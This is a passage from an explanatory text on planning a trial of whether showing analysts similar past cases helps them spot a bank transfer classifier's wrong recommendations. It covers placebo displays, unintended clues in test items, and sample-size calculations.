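The last display is a placebo that looks like the real one but shows cases that were not chosen for their similarity to the new transfer. The main measure is the share of right answers on transfers that the classifier gets wrong. With only two possible decisions, rejecting a wrong recommendation is the same as giving the right answer, so this measure works for all five groups. The researchers also need the share of right answers on transfers that the classifier gets right, to calculate the acceptance gap described earlier.

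The table shows two invented sets of results for the classifier's mistakes.

| Display | Right answers if the cases only persuade | Right answers if the cases inform |
|---|---|---|
| New transfer only | 65% | 65% |
| Recommendation | 60% | 60% |
| Similar cases | 64% | 72% |
| Recommendation and similar cases | 50% | 70% |
| Recommendation and random cases | 50% | 52% |

In the middle column, similar cases and random cases both lower error detection by ten points. Analysts seem to accept the recommendation because it comes with past cases, whatever those cases contain. In the last column, similar cases raise detection by ten points while random cases lower it, so analysts must be using something in the similar cases.

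That difference could come from the similarity of the cases or from their outcomes. If the real search covers the whole case base, it will sometimes return cases that contradict the recommendation, which the placebo never does. To separate the two explanations, researchers can add a group that sees random cases with the same mix of outcomes as the real neighbours.

Whoever runs the trial also has to decide when analysts see the recommendation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used several steps, such as asking for an answer before giving advice, and 4 gave the advice at once (some did both). Asking for a first answer shows how each person changes their mind, but it may also make people think harder than they would at work. This trial has a group without help for comparison, so it can show analysts everything at once, as the bank's own screen does.

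The test transfers can contain unintended clues. Mohammadi and colleagues found that sorting their first 300 synthetic CVs by length put all 75 of the best candidates at the top, because the language model had written longer CVs for stronger applicants. They generated a new set of similar length, but counting how many of the publication venues named in the job posting appeared in each CV still separated the candidate levels almost perfectly. In the bank's trial, analysts might discover that the classifier is usually wrong about round amounts. Before starting, the researchers should check whether one or two simple features can identify the wrong recommendations. If the same pattern exists in ordinary work, it is a useful warning, but if it comes from how they chose the transfers, they should choose again.

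### How many judgements does the trial need?

Suppose the researchers want to know whether similar cases reduce the detection of wrong recommendations from 60 to 50 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of judgements that each group must make about wrong recommendations is:

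*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With *p*₁ = 0.60 and *p*₂ = 0.50, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judgements per group. Detecting a smaller fall, from 60 to 55 per cent, would take about 1,530 per group. Chen and colleagues' encouraging results on showing a classifier's past errors were based on 78 such judgements.

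The formula assumes that all judgements are independent, but one analyst may be suspicious of everything and another of nothing. If each analyst judges *m* wrong recommendations, the researchers should multiply the number by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

The correlation *r* measures how alike one person's judgements are. If each analyst sees 12 wrong recommendations and *r* is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1, and each group needs about 809 judgements from 68 analysts. If 30 per cent of recommendations are wrong, each analyst has to judge 40 transfers to see 12 wrong recommendations. Five groups would need 340 analysts.

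Few banks have that many analysts. Several banks could run the trial together, or each analyst could use two or more displays on different transfers, in a balanced order. The second option needs fewer people because it compares analysts with themselves, but what they learn from one display may affect how they use the next. A bank could also begin with only the three groups that see a recommendation, which would take 204 analysts and still test whether similar cases do better than the placebo.

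Judgements about the same transfer are also related. If all 68 analysts in a group saw the same 12 mistakes, the result might depend on a few unusually deceptive transfers. The researchers should draw from a larger pool of mistakes and allow for differences between transfers in their analysis. Khan and Bhuyan faced a similar problem because one question could produce up to seven cited sentences. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions, so that sentences from the same question stayed together.

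They also fixed their main measure and comparisons in writing before calculating any results. The bank's trial should have one main comparison, between the recommendation alone and the recommendation with similar cases. If the researchers instead wanted to test four comparisons while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, they could allow each a risk of 1.25 per cent, which would raise the basic sample size from 385 to about 547 per group.

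Even a trial of this size can fail to rule out harm. With 385 independent judgements per group, the margin of error for the difference is about seven percentage points. If both groups detected the same share of errors, the true effect could still be a drop in detection of up to seven points, so the researchers should report the whole range of plausible effects.

The result also applies only to the versions the analysts used. When the bank replaces its embedding, it can first rerun the search on the transfers from the trial. If nearly all of them keep the same neighbours, the old result probably still holds, but if many get different ones, the bank needs a new trial.
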